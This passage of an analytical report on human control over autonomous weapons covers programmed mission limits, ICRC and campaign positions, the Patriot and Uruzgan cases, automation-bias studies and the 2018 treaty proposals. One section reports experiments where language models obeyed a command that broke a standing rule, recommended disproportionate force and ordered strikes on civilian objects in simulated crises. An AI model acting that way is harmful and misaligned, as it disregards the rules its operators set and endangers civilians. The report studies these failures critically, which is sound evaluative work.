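A supporter of programmed control could call the example unfair, because a competent programmer would limit the mission in time and space or tell the drones to stop and ask. This is a good reply, and the ICRC itself accepted that limits on task, surroundings, duration and area can make the consequences more predictable. If the commander had given the drones only 20 minutes after the last traffic count, most of the 20 military trucks would probably still have been there.

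A short mission also gives the recogniser fewer chances to go wrong. If the drones looked at each of the 980 civilian vehicles ten times, and each look carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of error, the drones would attack about ten vehicles instead of one. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because the recogniser might misidentify the same odd-looking van every time.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders put such limits into an "advance control directive". The document would list the missions and parameters the commander authorises, the terrain and weather the weapon is suited to, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It could help a commander notice an assumption, such as that traffic will stay much the same.

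A programmer could even make the drones watch for a change in the traffic. When the mission is approved, the recogniser classifies about 20 in every thousand vehicles as military. After the trucks have left, it classifies about three in every thousand that way, and the program could end the mission when the count falls that far. But if the aid agency's lorries have arrived in the meantime, the count is about 23 and the drones carry on, because the programmer planned only for a fall in the count.

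Having the drones stop and request approval is more robust. After the trucks have left, the drones would have to send their operator only about three pictures for every thousand vehicles, few enough for a person to examine properly. But if they request approval before every strike, the operator is controlling each strike, and the weapon no longer depends on programmed control alone. If they request it only when the software's confidence is low, the operator will not be asked about the high-confidence errors that Shroff described.

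Asking also requires someone who can answer. The ICRC regarded supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon as "absolute minimum requirements", but warned that even these would not solve every problem, partly because people tend to trust a machine's suggestions.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) addresses the case in which the link fails. Under its proposal, a legal officer would review the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan, and the weapon's software and hardware would enforce them as clauses before it acted. If the weapon lost contact, its authority would lapse at the limits set in the plan, which is a sensible default. But the proposal goes too far in describing this as the commander's judgement applied to each engagement at the speed of the system, because the commander would have made that judgement before launch.

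Programmed limits can therefore greatly reduce the danger, but only if someone who knows the place chooses them for the particular attack. The standard of control per attack requires this, whereas programmed control would allow an officer to copy the limits from last month's mission.

How often armed forces will have that knowledge depends on where they use the weapons. *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018) reports that a lieutenant colonel from the West Point military academy told the August panel that autonomous weapons are meant to help armed forces adapt to uncertain environments. If so, commanders will want them most where limits set in advance are most likely to be wrong.

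Clearing people from an area first could make it more predictable. Article 36 warned that this might gradually reverse the legal presumption, so that people who stayed might have to show that they were not targets, even though the law requires the attacker to establish that they are.

### Language models and written rules

Some researchers have tried giving rules to a machine as ordinary text. Solanki and colleagues built a simulated checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots, and used small language models to run it. For each command, their software finds the three stored rules with the most similar wording and passes them to the model with the machines' positions. The model then generates orders for the machines. The same model, given different instructions, checks whether the orders comply with the rules.

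The researchers tested four models on ten commands each. One command was to send everything to the east gate at once, although a rule required at least one machine at every gate. Some models followed the command and left the other gates unguarded. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight when scored by the judging model, but on seven when the researchers applied the rules strictly.

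With ten commands, a single mistake changes a model's score by ten percentage points, so the perfect result is weak evidence. The design could also overlook relevant rules of engagement. "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" shares no words with "Do not fire on persons who are surrendering", so a search based largely on similar wording could easily miss that rule. Neither the model that gives the orders nor the one that checks them would then use it. Another stored rule allows force only when sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, which does not make the hardest clause of the invented rule any easier to apply.

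*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of legal judgement. It gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The legal dilemmas included human shields, cultural sites, and infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use. The test measured how many of the applicable legal constraints each model's recommendation respected.

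The best model complied in 92 per cent of cases and the worst in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, the largest category. This is consistent with proportionality being hard to code, although the figure also depends on how many scenarios involved it. Small models, the kind that could run on equipment in the field, did worst. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers compressed the models to fit smaller computers or withheld some of the information. Models that had to set out their reasoning before answering committed fewer violations.

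*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which three language models acted for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the levels are weak evidence about current systems. The increase in accepted harm is still a reason to test software over a whole campaign, not only on single decisions.

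These experiments measured what language models recommend, so they are not evidence against coded boundaries or emitter lists. They were easier than a real mission in one respect, because Li and colleagues described each situation to the models in words, whereas the drone over the valley would first have to work out from its sensors that there were people in the tents. A program that complies 92 per cent of the time could be useful to an officer who checks its suggestions, but nobody would catch the other 8 per cent in a weapon that is unsupervised after launch.

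## The Red Cross and campaign groups: human control over each attack

The Red Cross and the groups campaigning for a ban wanted a person to be able to catch a weapon's errors before it strikes. They argued for this at the April 2018 session in a paper by the Red Cross, a statement by Human Rights Watch, and guidelines by Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They all asked for more than programmed control, but did not always distinguish control over each attack from control over each target.

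### What they asked for

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) came out of a two-day meeting with independent experts in August 2017. The ICRC wanted a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack, though it did not reject all autonomy. It did not think that human involvement in developing, deploying and activating the weapon was enough to establish this connection.

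The ICRC compared two instructions to show what autonomy changes. A soldier with an ordinary weapon attacks a specific armoured vehicle on a specific street corner, immediately. The user of an autonomous weapon authorises an attack on any armoured vehicle that fits a technical signature, somewhere within several square kilometres, at some point in the next minutes or hours. A cruise missile may also take a long time to arrive, but its user knows what it is supposed to hit.

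Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) called for people to control the selection and engagement of targets "in individual attacks". That wording could mean that a person picks every target or approves an attack that may include several targets.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, was more specific. He adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and judged each level:

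| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
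| 5 | Nothing, once the program is running | Unacceptable |

The first four levels are all versions of control per target, and Sharkey thought two of them too weak. There is no separate level for control per attack, so Level 5 covers both a commander who studies the valley that morning, confines the drone to the southern end for forty minutes and then launches it, and a commander who launches it without looking at the valley.

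Sharkey's closing conditions are closer to human control over each attack. A commander or operator should know the target area when starting a specific attack, take an active part in it, and have time to think about the targets and the likely harm. But he also required this person to be able to notice changes and stop the attack quickly, which a commander without a link to the drone cannot do.

### Legal judgement depends on the circumstances

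Human Rights Watch argued that nobody can program a machine in advance for every complex situation, so a human has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The proportionality rule is hard to code, which supports this argument, but if it relied only on the current limits of software, better software could undermine it.

Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, asked the audience at a campaign event what role they would want humans to play in war if they had all the technology they could imagine. He said that the law of armed conflict places its duties on people and does not treat machines as legal agents. If so, a person has to make the legal judgement however good the software is, and needs the relevant facts to make it.

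Those facts go out of date. To illustrate this, the ICRC contrasted a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering.

The best reply is that the law requires a judgement about each attack, which can have many targets. An artillery officer does not assess each soldier in a trench separately. If a commander knows the southern end of the valley well enough to say that a strike on any radar truck there would be proportionate, they have made the judgement the law requires, even without knowing which truck the drone will hit.

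This reply is convincing, so the legal argument supports control per attack. The argument also goes further, because attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A state could answer that its commander could not reach the drone, but the state chose to field a drone without a radio link.

### Responsibility needs someone who could foresee the result

Human Rights Watch thought it would be "legally difficult and often unfair" to hold a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* explains the legal difficulty. International criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a court may be unable to prove any of these when many people shared the decisions and the weapon's behaviour was hard to predict.

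A state can close part of this gap by making whoever activates the weapon responsible for it, much as the United States proposed. The ICRC accepted that this helps with legal responsibility but thought that moral responsibility requires more. After a strike, investigators could explain that the victims matched the stored signature, but they might not be able to say why anyone had wanted to kill those people in those circumstances.

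But foresight is a matter of degree. An officer who sends the drone into an inhabited valley based on last week's pictures may not foresee the particular deaths, but can foresee that such deaths are likely. The launch itself is then reckless, and a court could judge it. Soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill people whose presence nobody could have expected, and few would say those weapons are beyond human control.

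Holding a commander responsible therefore requires that the commander could foresee the range of likely results, which again means human control over each attack. If a person had to approve each target, it would be easier to find someone to blame, but that might not be the person who was responsible.

### Dignity requires a person to decide on a death

In 2016 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a CCW meeting that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. The ICRC quotes him as saying they become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this argument, how people die matters as well as how many die, even when they are enemy soldiers. A soldier can decide not to shoot even when the law allows it, and that choice is lost when a weapon attacks whenever the target signature matches.

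Supporters of autonomy reply that results matter more. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the families in the tents would presumably prefer the machine. The ICRC answered that claims of lower civilian risk depend on the context and lack supporting evidence, while the loss of dignity is a concern in every context. Its point about the evidence is fair, but it does not settle what to do if better evidence appears.

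A second reply to the dignity argument seems harder to answer. If dignity requires considering people as individuals before killing them, artillery has long violated it, because a gunner who shells a trench considers no one in it individually. A defender of the argument could say that the gunner has at least decided to kill the people in that trench at that moment. But that is a decision about the attack as a whole, so this defence weakens the case for requiring a decision about each death.

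In its strongest form, the dignity argument is the only one of the three that requires human control over each target, and only where people may die. It applies to the crew of a tank attacked with a BONUS shell, but not to the sea mines or the mortar shells that C-RAM shoots down. The ICRC similarly thought that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people altogether, and might limit weapons aimed at objects according to the danger to people in or near them.

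The ICRC also collected opinion surveys. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. Opposition ranged from 31 per cent in India to 69 per cent in Russia, whose government was among the most reluctant to restrict them. In a 2011 survey, 81 per cent rejected autonomous weapons but only 53 per cent rejected remote-controlled drones, so some of the unease is about autonomy itself. The ICRC cautioned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, and that respondents may have had different weapons in mind.

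### The Patriot shootdowns

A person at the controls can still make a bad judgement. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003.

One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile anti-radiation missile. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working on its own because vital communications equipment was still in transit, and that its newly trained operators had less than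 a minute to decide. The British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the operators had waited.

People had written the rules of engagement and the criteria by which the system classified the Tornado. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the inquiry named both as key factors, along with firing doctrine and training. The case therefore counts against programmed control as well as against relying on a hurried operator.

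In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for much of the previous 35 years, describes how the second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

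The information that could have prevented this was available. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that an early-warning aircraft had been tracking the jet as friendly, but that the Patriot operator was not monitoring the available data.

An army board thought the officer could still have aborted the missile and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unwarranted because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared its operators to oversee it. Someone with a few seconds to stop a weapon is easy to blame afterwards, even if the system's design and the training left little chance of judging well.

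Sharkey, who misdates the shootdowns to 2004, cites them as errors caused by allowing only a short time for a veto, as Level 4 on his scale does. They are strong evidence against Level 4 but weaker evidence against Level 1, because neither crew had the time or information that Level 1 requires.

### Three and a half hours over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team in the Afghan province of Uruzgan had intelligence that an attack was coming, and the crew of a Predator drone saw two vehicles driving towards the team. The crew watched them for about three and a half hours, so lack of time was not the problem. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the occupants could pray, were joined by a third, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team.

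Analysts elsewhere were studying the same video. Their descriptions were less threatening than the drone crew's, and they reported children. The crew received that information, but the ground force, which had to decide on the strike, did not. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles with missiles and rockets, causing 23 civilian casualties by CNA's count.

People chose these targets and had far longer to think than most operators will, so the strike appears to have met the standard of control per target. Sharkey could reply, correctly, that nobody involved had the full awareness of the situation that he requires, but combat rarely allows it. If every mistake is taken to show that control was missing, no evidence could count against the standard.

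The case also gives some support to keeping a person in control at the final stage of an attack. The helicopter crews saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, recognised that they might be women, and stopped firing. For a weapon that could not be recalled to do the same, someone would have had to program that recognition in advance.

### Lewis's alternative to a final human decision

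Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA study, presented the F/A-18 and Uruzgan cases at a side event on 10 April 2018, according to Digital Watch. He argued that wider human involvement might protect civilians better than insisting that a human make the final decision. Merel Ekelhof, who moderated the event, made a related argument in the Naval War College Review (2018), where she looked for meaningful human control in the whole military targeting process.

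Lewis had evidence from Afghanistan that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused there. In one case, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four figures digging on a ridge, one of them apparently carrying a weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.

From 2009, planners for the international force in Afghanistan began looking for risks to civilians earlier when preparing operations. They placed snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery and bombs. They also used surveillance to learn about normal daily life in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or increase in the force's own casualties. Lewis attributed much of this to soldiers having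 to make fewer decisions under immediate pressure.

He also cited a study of drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan. In the period it covered, drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times higher than manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. The causes included complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. Lewis concluded that the CCW should focus on reducing mistaken attacks through whatever combination of measures works, and stop treating the trigger pull as the main safeguard.

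This evidence is stronger than the support for most of the arguments in Geneva, and it gives the British life-cycle view some of the support it lacked. But soldiers in Afghanistan still made the final decision after 2009. The changes show that preparation improves those decisions, but not that armed forces could do without them. Lewis also had no results from autonomous weapons for comparison.

His evidence does count against treating control per target as sufficient, but it is much more favorable to control per attack. A recent study of who lives in the valley, where they sleep and which roads they use is what a commander needs to limit the drone sensibly.

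### How readily people follow a machine

Sharkey rejected Level 3, in which a person approves the program's choice, mainly because of automation bias. This is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. He drew on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Fast thinking suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story, so an operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may take the rakes for rifles. He also cited an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who only approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

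*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people had a strong tendency to defer to a robot. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed they were right in only 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing.

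*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports much lower figures for 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

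In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in training, which suggests that they considered how far it deserved trust.

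Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust, because the researchers seem to have included trials in which the algorithm confirmed a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have produced about 524 easy trials with an algorithm, close to the 516 that the researchers counted.

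The gap between the two experiments probably has a lot to do with whether people could check the advice. In the easier rounds, the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a mark that had disappeared. An operator with a clear live picture of the tents is more like the cadets, and one who receives a blurred frame and a confidence score is more like Holbrook's participants. Both groups also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, so an operator who sees only the machine's choice and an approval button may do worse than either.

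Research outside the military has also found automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a machine's errors when doing so took extra effort.

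The evidence therefore does not support rejecting every system in which a person approves the machine's choice, as Sharkey does. Approval can be a safeguard if the operator has time, can check the target independently, and can refuse as easily as accept. Training also seems to help, although none of the cadets was tired or under fire, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their training from other differences between them and the public.

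### Limits on the weapon, the place and the operator's role

Two years after the 2018 talks, researchers from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC tried to turn the general demand for control into practical measures. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, proposed combining three kinds of measure, which could apply to the drone over the valley as follows:

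- Limits on how the weapon operates cover its targets, area, duration and effects, and the means of deactivating it. The drone may attack only radar trucks, in the southern end, for forty minutes, and then shuts itself down.
- Limits on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon. The commander launches only if reconnaissance shows no tents in the southern end, and cancels the mission if troops cannot keep the road closed.
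- Measures for human-machine interaction let a person supervise and intervene. An operator watches the drone's pictures and can call it back.

The legal test is whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and can limit them as the law requires. This is a form of control over each attack, and is more useful than a demand for "meaningful" control because a commander can ask what is still uncertain and which measure would reduce that uncertainty. If jamming makes the radio link unreliable, limiting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter mission might compensate.

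Such exchanges could be abused, as they could under the British approach, but the test sets a minimum because the commander must be reasonably certain of the effects. A commander who does not know who is in the valley would fail it, even with an excellent sensor. Boulanin and colleagues did not say how certain a commander must be, and two armies could set different standards. They also thought ethical concerns might require further limits on weapons designed or used against people.

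### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted firmer rules. In 2019 they proposed a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels, with Levels 1 and 2 as the default for all weapons. States could agree on exceptions, each written as a rule allowing a lower level of control for a particular weapon, task and setting.

They suggested Level 3, in which a person approves the program's choice, for military objectives that planners have already identified and mapped. The same level could be enough for targets that appear during a mission if the setting is simple and a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. Level 4, in which a person supervises the weapon and can override it, could be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as with Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. They ruled out Level 5. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would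 be reasons for stricter control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

To justify an exception, a state would have to show that the person still performs three functions: preventing unlawful attacks, making it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. These functions closely match the arguments from law, responsibility and dignity.

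Under this proposal, C-RAM would qualify for the defence exception. The mine-clearing system could probably meet Level 3, because its targets do not move. The drone loiters, so an operator would have to choose the truck.

The BONUS shell is hard to classify. Nobody can recall it, so it seems to belong at Level 5, even if an observer has just checked the area it will search. Amoroso and Tamburrini could count aiming at a known tank as the human choice of target, but then they would have to say how large the search area can get before aiming no longer counts as choosing. The shell is easier to judge by the standard of control over each attack, which depends on what the commander knew about that area.

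Exceptions based on a weapon's task also need policing. The ICRC reported a warning that forces may introduce a weapon for defence and later use it to attack.

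## Treaty, political declaration or existing law: the proposals of 2018

On the last day of the April session and again in August, delegations discussed what kind of text should contain a standard of human control. Some wanted a treaty, and others a political declaration, which commits governments publicly but not legally. Another group thought that the law of armed conflict already required enough. Several delegations also called for a moratorium on developing the weapons, though the UN report does not mention how long it would last or what would end it.

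### A treaty on meaningful human control

Austria, Brazil and Chile made the most specific proposal. In August they asked the convention's parties to decide, at their annual meeting in November, to set up an expert group that would negotiate a legally binding instrument. The instrument's purpose would be "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions in lethal autonomous weapons systems".

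This mandate would have started negotiations without requiring any state to keep weapons under human control. Any resulting protocol would have bound only the states that joined it.

The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it, so the wording points to what people do when they use a weapon, not only when they design it. It doesn't specify how much they must do. If a commander controls the selection by studying the valley and confining the drone to the southern end, control over each attack would be enough. If controlling the selection means picking the truck, an operator would have to see the truck first. A government that relies on programming could even claim that its engineers control the selection through the software, and negotiators would then have to decide whether such control is "meaningful".

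Wareham, who coordinated the campaign for a ban, thought negotiations were the best place to resolve these differences. Other delegations wanted a shared understanding of human control, or of the weapons themselves, before any negotiation. Surber counts Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States among the states that preferred to continue discussions.

States can begin negotiating a weapons treaty without an agreed definition, as they did with cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch reproduces a proposal that Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden made to the CCW in November 2006. In almost the same words, they asked for an expert group to negotiate on "the humanitarian concerns posed by cluster munitions", without defining the weapon. The parties did not agree to the proposal, and supportive governments negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside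 the CCW. They agreed on the definition during those negotiations, including the exemption that the BONUS shell qualifies for. However, China, Russia and the United States have not joined that treaty.

Austria, Brazil and Chile also went further in 2018 than the 2006 proposal they used as a model, because they named a solution as well as a problem. A government that objected to the idea of "human control", as the United States did, would have conceded the main point by accepting their mandate. A mandate to address the concerns that didn't mention control might have been easier to accept, but it would also have committed governments to less.

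Human Rights Watch supported the proposal while continuing to call for a ban. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, argued that requiring meaningful human control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. This is true of a weapon that nobody could ever control, but less true of the BONUS shell, because a commander's control over it depends on how well they know the target area. A rule about control would allow the shell in some cases and forbid it in others, while a ban would have to allow or forbid it in all cases.

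A rule about human control mostly binds commanders and operators, while a ban on a weapon can also stop ministries from developing or buying it.

### Prohibitions, regulations and a count of supporters

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, submitted a paper before the April session calling for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations on lethal autonomous weapons systems". This suggests that states would ban some weapons and restrict the use of others, but the phrase does not indicate which. The African states were a little more specific. They wanted a treaty "at the earliest" and a ban on weapons "not under human control", though they did not define control.

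By the end of the April session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 26 states in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined the list that week, though the campaign noted that China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. Bolivia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe were on the list but did not attend the session.

Other counts were higher because they used different criteria. In May 2018 the campaign listed at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate new law, whether or not it contained a ban. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that more than 100 states had called for a binding instrument. That total presumably includes members of the Non-Aligned Movement that had taken no position of their own, and the campaign was still inviting governments to endorse the group statements individually.

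In April, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. Wareham reports that about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for new law at that time. In May, the campaign listed twelve opponents, including Australia, Germany, South Korea and Turkey.

The 26 could have outvoted the five objectors, but the talks required consensus. Four of the objectors were permanent members of the UN Security Council. China, the remaining permanent member, sided with the 26.

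### The Franco-German declaration

France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017, and Surber lists Switzerland as another supporter in August 2018. The declaration would have affirmed that humans should be responsible for making final decisions on the use of force and for maintaining control over autonomous weapons. States could then have developed codes of conduct, exchanged information to build confidence, and set up a technology review to warn them of relevant developments.

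Read literally, the part about final decisions is a strict standard. The last decision before the drone strikes is which truck to hit, so a person would have to choose the truck, and programmed control would not meet the standard. But "final" could also mean the last decision a human makes, which might be the order to launch. France could have accepted either reading, because it thought people should make the "critical decisions" but did not identify them.

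The declaration would have applied to the governments that endorsed it, but it would not have been legally binding. It was "without prejudice to policy outcomes", so a state could endorse it without accepting that a treaty should follow. But some delegations supported it as a step towards a treaty, because they doubted that a non-binding text would be enough.

Germany's proposal for the group's 2019 work was milder. Its amendment kept the existing mandate almost word for word and added a focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". It did not mention human control, and the document could have been anything from a draft treaty to a list of good practices. Because the amendment only set a goal for the next ten days of meetings, it was easier to accept than a negotiating mandate, but the group could have met that goal with a text that changed nothing. The group recommended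 its existing mandate without the amendment.

### Relying on the law that already exists

The delegations that opposed new rules thought that existing law already applied to autonomous weapons. Some argued that applying it better would be enough to keep the necessary human involvement in the use of force. One view in the UN report is that this law needs no modernisation or adaptation.

An advantage of this position is that the basic rules of distinction and proportionality already bind every state, including those that would never join a new treaty. The rules also apply to weapons that nobody has invented yet, so states do not need to agree on a definition.

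Its weakness is that none of those rules specifies how much control a person must have. Austria (2025) later argued that the law of armed conflict "was designed for humans", and that states need clear legal guidance before applying it to algorithms. A government that sends the drone into the valley can say that its commander made the legal judgements before launch. Another government may think those judgements were out of date by the time of the strike, but existing law sets no limit on time or search area that it could cite.

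Some delegations proposed practical measures that would need no new law. States could compare their procedures for reviewing weapons and collect good examples in a compendium. They could also set up a standing group of technical experts to monitor new developments. Such measures might reveal that one country tests its image-recognition software much less thoroughly than others, but they would not require any country to change its practice.

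### China's ban on weapons with five features

China appeared to join the supporters of a ban on 13 April, when its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the campaign asked for details, the delegation confirmed that the ban would not cover development or production.

The effect of such a ban depends on which weapons count as fully autonomous. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, drew attention to the definition in a paper that China had issued a few days earlier. It gave the weapons five features, and China later made clear that its ban was for weapons with all five. Suppose that the drone over the valley has no radio link and has just killed the families in their tents:

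| Feature | China's description | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload sufficient to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Yes, if the launch does not count as intervention |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes, because nobody can reach it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, because it attacks only radar trucks |
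| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software is fixed |

The drone lacks two of the five features, so a state could accept the ban and go on using it. The ban still wouldn't cover the drone if it could learn in flight, since it would still be looking for radars. The ban would apply only if the drone also attacked regardless of what it found. But existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on using such a weapon would add almost nothing. Few commanders would want one, because it might attack their own troops.

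Kania thought that a ban on these terms could be merely symbolic and might even legitimise the weapons it left out. A weapon with an off switch, for example, would fall outside the definition. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary has a much broader concept, the "artificial intelligence weapon", which uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That description would fit the drone. On the day of the delegation's announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

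Some points support China's position. Arms control has often begun by banning only the use of a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for instance, banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to keep stockpiling them. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study based on interviews with Chinese delegates. The delegates did not consider China's definition narrow, because they expected weapons with no human oversight to become technologically possible soon, especially in the United States. That may explain why the definition includes autonomy and evolution, but not why a weapon must also be indiscriminate before a ban applies.

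China's position had also shifted. In 2016 it supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper dropped that support, but within days its delegation called for a ban. Kania suggested that China might want to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its options open. Kania also doubted that the Chinese military would release weapons it could not control, because its commanders value central control so highly. If so, the ban would have restricted China very little.

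### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In 2022, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have all five features, and states could negotiate a legal instrument to prohibit them. The paper introduces the five features with the words "not limited to", so China could add conditions and narrow the category further.

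Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them "at any time", and the weapons must comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

China's classification of weapons as acceptable or unacceptable leaves out the ones that are hardest to judge. The drone without a radio link distinguishes between targets and does not learn, so it isn't unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable either. The BONUS shell also fits neither category.

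The condition for acceptable weapons is strict. A weapon that people can suspend at any time would meet the standard of control over each target, provided that they know enough to decide when to stop it. But China proposed that each country regulate these weapons with measures "based on their own national situation". The condition would therefore have had no international force, and the binding ban would have applied to weapons that hardly anyone wants.

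*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) describes China's understanding of the human role as having "many shades of grey". *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of Chinese official, military and academic writing, found that China uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. China's *Working paper* (2025) for that November's meeting of the parties supported further discussion in the expert group but did not mention a ban or the two categories.

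### Strength and legal force are separate choices

China's position shows that the legal form of a proposal doesn't determine how strict it is, since a treaty can require much less than a political declaration. The table therefore sorts the proposals by both the control they would have required and their legal force. It includes China's later standard for acceptable weapons for comparison.

| Control required | New binding treaty | Political declaration | No new international rule |
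|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, at least on a literal reading | Austria, Brazil and Chile: meaningful human control over the critical functions | France and Germany: humans make the final decisions on force | China in 2022: people can suspend acceptable weapons at any time, but each state sets its own measures |
| Some, but the amount is open | Non-Aligned Movement: prohibitions and regulations; African states: a ban on weapons not under human control | None in the UN report | Existing law: whatever human involvement compliance requires |
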